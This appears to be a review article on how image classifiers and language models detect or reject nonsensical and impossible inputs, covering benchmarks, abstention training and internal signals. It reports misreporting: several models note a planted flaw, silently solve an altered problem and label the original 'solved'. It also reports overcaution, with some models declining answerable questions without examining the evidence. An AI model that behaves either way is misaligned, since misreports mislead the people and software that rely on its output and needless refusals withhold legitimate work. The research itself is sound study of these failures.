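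Other defences work on an existing classifier. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is based on the observation that small changes to an input affect the detector score less for valid inputs than for foreign ones, so its detector searches for changes that lower the score. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that this helped against small changes, but that changes of size 8/255, chosen to raise the scores of foreign pictures, cut the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.20 or less.

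Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and takes the median score. If the median is high enough to suggest a valid input, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores are close together. At 8/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of the top softmax probability from 0.04 to 0.53. The best version reached 0.59 but still accepted 82% of foreign pictures at the 95% threshold.

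More noise gives more protection but makes valid and foreign pictures harder to tell apart. In another version of ROSS, a noise level of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.91 without a search and 0.19 with one. At 0.1, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.54, and at 0.25 they were 0.59 and 0.50.

Stoica and colleagues mostly aimed their searches at the underlying score. Their one search aimed at ROSS itself was weaker. Given how earlier detectors fared, this is only modest evidence that a better search would also fail. The evidence for *TriScore* (2026) is weaker still. Its AUROC stayed above 0.62 on every network tested, but all the attacks targeted the classifier rather than the detector.

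### Does a validity check add protection?

The argument for adding a check is that two imperfect parts can make up for each other's weaknesses, and Meinke and colleagues' results support it. Against house numbers, outlier exposure alone had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to zero under search. The small certified network alone had an AUROC of only 0.73 without a search, but its guarantee was 0.66. Together they had an AUROC of 0.98 and a guarantee of 0.53, so the combination kept the ordinary performance of outlier exposure and much of the certified network's guarantee.

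The case against relying on the filter is that it and the classifier together form one larger learned function, and a search can target the whole function. If both parts learned from similar data, they may share mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a disagreement from 2018 about whether better training can remove such mistakes. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but get the wrong label, and thought no feasible amount of extra computation would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that a large enough network with enough data could learn to resist altered inputs.

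The essay cautiously sides with Christiano, citing an experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist small changes to images, then searched for somewhat larger changes that would still fool them. These larger changes also altered what people saw in the images, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers' remaining mistakes were therefore closer to human ones. But a commenter on the essay objects that this kind of training needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and correct labels for everything within that limit. A search that can produce any input has no such limit.

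A learned check is therefore worth adding against accidental nonsense and against people who cannot study it or make many attempts. It protects much less against a search aimed directly at it, and current results give little reason to rely on it there, particularly for near inputs. Written rules don't have this weakness. A program that checks dates against a calendar will reject 31 April however long someone searches, so any part of validity that someone can write as a rule is better checked that way.

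## How language models handle nonsensical questions

A language model can already output "I don't know", whereas a digit classifier can only choose among ten digits unless an eleventh option is added. The language model can also reject a question's premise ("there is no largest prime") or ask for clarification ("which dog do you mean?"). However, it accepts any text as input, so it has no equivalent of the type checker that stops a program from adding a number to a word.

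Language models are now expected to do whatever task the user gives them, and a bare "I don't know" is often not the best response to a nonsensical question. Someone who asks which weekday 31 April falls on would rather hear that April has only 30 days.

### Sense depends on context

Linguists have built several collections of sentences that are supposed to make no sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) paid people to rate 200 sentences from five of these collections on a scale from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"). They then had two small language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, write a situation in which each sentence might make sense, and the raters scored each sentence again in that context.

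People judged only 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical, and only 24.5% when the sentences were given a context. Two raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score, but the score rose to 6 after Llama described a context in which flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run. Neither model could write a context that made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

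The percentages are rough because raters agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.16) and "purely nonsensical" seems to cover more than the lowest score, which made up just 56 of the 800 ratings in context. But context clearly helped, raising the average rating from about 3.9 to about 5.4. No fixed list of strings could therefore define the valid inputs to a language model, and a filter that sees sentences without their context will refuse some that make sense in context.

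The two models also gave lower scores than people did to sentences without context. Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2, even though both could usually write a context that made the sentence more sensible. A model that screens isolated sentences may therefore refuse many that it could make sense of by adding context.

An older worry is that models mistake unfamiliar questions for nonsense. In 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-3, an early language model, could often pick out nonsensical questions if told to answer them with "yo be real". The computer scientist Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would also dismiss meaningful questions on odd subjects. Detectors of nonsensical inputs make the same mistake when they reject a 7 because it is written in chalk.

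### Nonsense in technical language

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* describes a question asking how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 questions about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong.

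Three language models judge each response as "clear pushback" (the model rejected the question), "partial challenge" (it raised some problems but still went along with the premise), or "accepted nonsense" (it answered as if the question were valid). The table gives the share of responses judged to be clear pushback. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the project's May 2026 update. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published the other figures earlier that year.

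| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat (OpenAI) | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 2% |

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Anthropic's models then improved quickly. Opus 4.1 clearly pushed back 43% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 91% of the time. Size explains only part of the variation between models. DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 but pushed back far less often, so Arena concludes that the difference comes mostly from training.

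Extra reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and several model families did worse with it. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use more of their reasoning to build an answer than to check whether the question makes sense.

All 100 questions in the benchmark are nonsensical, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how often models reject sensible questions. One of the three judges, Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-ranked model, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time.

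Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, objects that the score mixes whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it then refuses to engage. GPT-5.5 chat, for example, clearly rejected 34 questions and partly challenged another 39, so it noticed something wrong with 73. Counting only clear pushback leaves out more than half of those.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to people who state something false. Some models pushed back, but often indirectly or with mixed signals, and their responses were ineffective at correcting or preventing misconceptions among readers. A partial challenge is probably also a failure, though a different one from not noticing the error.

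### Questions with something missing

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem in *AbstentionBench* by including answerable questions. They combined 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 questions in total. A typical unanswerable question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems.

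The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: no known answer, a false premise, out-of-date information, a matter of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Not all of them are nonsensical. A question about events after the model's training has a correct answer that the model cannot know, whereas a question with a false premise has no correct direct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. A small language model classified the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

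The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained on average 24% less than the models they were built from, even in maths and science, where reasoning improved their accuracy on answerable problems. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often invented information missing from the questions, and they frequently expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers.

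Later studies found similar effects in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions. The instruction-only versions did better on questions they should decline than on questions they should answer, whereas the reasoning models tended to do worse on questions they should decline. The reasoning models also reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with a picture of the scene. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 abstain less often.

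A model can also avoid the nonsensical part of a question by answering the rest. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives an example that falsely states that quenching and tempering, two heat treatments for metal, are the same, then asks how enthalpy, a measure of heat content, applies to metalworking. One model explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement, although it called the statement a factual error when asked to judge the question.

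### Impossible problems in mechanics

Anyone who knows the subject can see the flaw in such a question, but some questions have flaws that appear only after a calculation. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on problems whose flaws require calculation to find, at the end of September 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other changes a single number or assumption to make the situation physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million.

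In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. Under the stated loads, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The valid version gives this value as the reading of a gauge at that end. The flawed version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downward, which contradicts the mechanics, but nothing in the wording suggests a mistake.

Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it gave the status "cannot solve" or withheld a required number. They measured solving ability on a separate set of 25 valid problems.

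| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also rejected all 30. Among the 14 models, those that solved more valid problems generally rejected more flawed ones, but there were large exceptions. Opus 4.8, for example, solved three more valid problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only a quarter as many flawed ones.

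The models rarely rejected the valid versions, except for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems and 10 of the flawed ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections aren't evidence that it found any flaws. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

### Noticing the flaw and reporting "solved"

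Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem 12 times between them. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw. In 11 of these, it then changed the problem into one that could be solved, solved that, and reported the original as "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set the reading aside and calculated how far the end would lift. (AI raters classified these replies and no person checked their labels, but separate checks of the numbers support them.)

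An engineer who reads the whole reply might find the correction helpful, but software that checks only the status would receive "solved" and numbers for a different problem from the one posed. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that software would use. Eight of the 12 misses were on the beam problem with the gauge, where ignoring one bad reading is natural, so the pattern may be less common on other problems.

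Older models failed in other ways. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it took a downward gauge reading as proof that the end of a beam had stayed down. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. Haiku 4.5 mostly did not examine the premise.

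These results reverse the order of the companies on BullshitBench. Anthropic's models were far ahead there in early 2026, yet its later Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 accepted most of the impossible mechanics problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30, while the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected only 34 of Gostev's 100 questions. The comparison is loose because the model versions and the scoring differ, but it fits a distinction between nonsense that is obvious on reading, like the question about invoice fonts, and nonsense that takes a calculation to find. To reject the beam problem, a model has to work out which way the end moves, much as one has to know some mathematics to see that there is no largest prime.

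### The wording of the options

Inability to find the flaw does not fully explain Opus 4.8's score, though. Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models about a day later, with two sets of options. In the first, the models could answer "solved" or "cannot solve", as before. In the second, they could answer "solved" or "flawed", and were asked for the type of defect and a reason. Neither version included an instruction to check the problem. Sonnet 5's results cover only 16 pairs because it reached a usage limit.

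| Model | Flawed rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed rejected, "flawed" | Valid solved, "cannot solve" | Valid solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12/30 | 30/30 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9/30 | 30/30 | 24/30 | 19/30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 25/30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0/16 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 7/16 |

With the second set of options, Opus 4.8 rejected every flawed problem. "Cannot solve" can mean that the model lacks the ability or that no solution exists, and a model that has just solved a corrected version of the problem may not consider it accurate. The word "flawed" removes that ambiguity. It may also prompt the model to look for flaws, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned one in most of its earlier misses.

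After the change, three of the models solved fewer valid problems. Most of the failures on valid problems were wrong or incomplete answers, and only a few were false refusals (two each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5). The number of pairs in which the model solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8, but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

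These scores can also be unstable. In the retest, Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems, after rejecting 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary that much on their own.

### Asking only whether it is possible

A model may fail to notice that a load is impossible because it miscalculates the limit. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests this with problems about beams that collapse above a certain load and disks that burst above a certain speed. Yang and Wang set each load or speed a known percentage above or below the limit, and separately asked the models to calculate the limit. They made 4,860 calls to 12 models.

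Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% past the limit, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 valid designs. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected at most 2 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, even though some of the loads were 10% or 30% too high. Their typical error when asked for the limit was at most 0.014%, so inaccurate arithmetic cannot explain their failure to reject the impossible beams.

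The models could also judge feasibility when that was the only question. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new, impossible designs when it had to give a full answer with a single status. It rejected all 40 when asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20 impossible beams in full answers and rejected all 20 when asked only about feasibility. Neither model refused a valid design in either condition. In 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design, Opus 5 wrote that the design exceeded the limit but still reported "solved".

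Yang and Wang tested two explanations. One is that a model might report "solved" to avoid discarding correct answers, because the beam problem asks for four quantities and three of them have correct values whatever the load. Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 beams when the problem asked for none of these three quantities and 18 of 20 when it asked for all three, whereas this explanation predicts fewer rejections as more of them are included.

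The other explanation was that the original text was ambiguous. It did not say which of two beam sections sets the strength at the middle support, and most of the overloaded beams could carry their loads if it were the stronger one. When the text specified the section and said that the numbers were exact, Opus 5's rejections rose only from 0 to 5 of 20. In 13 of the 15 replies that still accepted the load, Opus 5 also wrote that the load was impossible.

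Calculating the answer with a program did not help either. When Opus 5 could run Python, it accepted an impossible design in 28 replies, and in 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. In those 22 replies, the model had calculated the relevant limit but did not use it to decide whether the design was possible.

Yang and Wang suggest asking about feasibility first and requesting the full answer only if the reply is yes, but they caution that this remedy needs testing. GPT-6-Luna, a weaker model, refused 10 to 13 of 20 valid disks in full answers and none when asked only about feasibility, but it still accepted 6 of 20 impossible ones.

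### Refusing too much

Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models questions about changes in land use from four decades of satellite images, and always allows the answer "insufficient evidence". That was the correct answer to 12 of the questions. Ten models each gave it in at least 30 of 36 attempts at these questions, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5.

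GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 flawed problems in the first mechanics study, but it also answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of attempts at one group of answerable questions, usually without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. On 41 questions that require a map, GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of the time and was right in 98.0% of the attempts it answered. GPT-6 Sol declined 8.1% of the time and was right in 77.9%. Out of 1,000 attempts, these rates give:

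| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 407 | 8 | 585 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 716 | 203 | 81 |

Under Chow's rule, GPT-6 Astra does better when the penalty for declining is less than about 0.39 times the penalty for a wrong answer. That condition would suit a legal dispute over land better than a rough survey. But a cautious model can waste effort by declining before it looks at evidence that would have settled the question.

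### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because of how people grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, as in an exam without negative marking.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. The table gives its expected score under three penalties for a wrong answer.

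| Points for a wrong answer | Guess the other 30 | Say "I don't know" to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 70 |
| −1 | 55 | 70 |
| −9 | −125 | 70 |

With no penalty, a developer who wants to top the ranking should train the model to guess. To make abstaining the better choice whenever confidence is below $t$, the penalty must be $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering with a probability $p$ of being right is then

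$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. For $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1, and one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5. This is Chow's rule again, with $c = 1 - t$.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also trace the first false statements to the initial training on text, because a model that cannot distinguish true statements from similar false ones will produce some of the false ones. The training text rarely labels false statements as false, so it provides few of the labelled negative examples that the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues requires.

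Yang and Wang put the penalty of 9 in a prompt, without retraining. On the impossible disks, Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 5 of 18 to all 18, and Opus 5's from 9 to 18, with no false refusals. But Haiku 5.5 then refused 16 of 20 valid beams. The prompt also made the option of declining more prominent, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

Guessing under uncertainty does not fully explain why a model writes that a load is impossible and then reports "solved", since the model does not appear to be unsure about the flaw. Errors in test questions may create another incentive. Such errors are common, and Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half the items in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. If a question has a misprint, a model can earn the point by working out the intended question, but it earns nothing by explaining that the question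 is impossible. Training on such questions could teach a model to repair flawed problems without mentioning the repair.

A penalty for wrong answers would not change this unless the test also includes flawed questions and marks answers to them as wrong. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, gets such questions by reusing some submissions that its organisers rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions. A model gets credit only if it explains that the question has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that does not engage with the mathematics counts as wrong, so a model cannot succeed by refusing everything.

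### Training models to abstain

The effect of training on abstention depends on which questions the training includes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers published after each stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers and to match people's preferences improved abstention in most of the six groups of questions, but not when context was missing. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, made abstention worse. Training in which nearly every problem has an answer gives a model few examples of when to abstain.

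One suggestion is to add questions with missing context to the training data, much as a classifier can be trained with outliers. This probably has the same weakness, because a model trained to reject questions about invoice fonts may learn to recognise a style of nonsense without learning to check whether a beam would collapse. A simpler option is a system prompt that describes when to abstain. On AbstentionBench, this increased abstention with little increase in unnecessary abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it makes models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

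*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a sentence to each prompt indicating how much reward the model will get for "I don't know", with values from 0.2 to 0.8 during training. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below the reward for abstaining. The same model could then be cautious for a doctor and more willing to guess for someone brainstorming. The model must still recognise that a nonsensical question has no right answer. Otherwise it will estimate its chance of success from how well it can answer a corrected version of the question.

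### Signals inside the model

If a model's internal state already distinguishes valid questions from nonsensical ones, developers might use that signal directly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced one such mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to say it cannot answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known people suppress this circuit and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the circuit stays active. When the researchers switched on the features for known people in a question about someone the model did not know, it invented facts about that person.

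This mechanism responds to familiarity, so it helps with questions about obscure people. It would probably not help with a question about an overloaded beam, because all the terms are familiar.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for a signal of impossibility itself in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. He started with 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. For each, he wrote three variations and a similar statement that makes sense, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to label each of the resulting 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (an open conceptual question).

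The model chose the right label 55.3% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. If the three labels other than "coherent" count as one, it correctly labelled 92.6% of the problematic statements but only 7 of the 17 coherent ones.

Lee then trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activity just before it answered, and tested it only on cases left out of training. Its accuracy, averaged over coherent and problematic statements, was 79% at the best layer, compared with 67% for the model's own answers. The internal activity therefore seems to contain information that the model does not fully use in its answers. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 54%, so the signal was not just vocabulary. As with the features of image classifiers, finding the signal required labelled examples of both coherent and problematic statements.

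The experiment is small, and Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so the classifier might have picked up some other difference between the controls and the rest. He also did not alter the signal to see whether the model's answers changed, so it is unclear whether the model uses it. *TIPS* (2026) addresses that question in eight larger open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It uses patterns in their internal activity to detect ambiguous or otherwise ill-posed questions, then adjusts that activity to steer the model towards abstaining or asking what the user meant.
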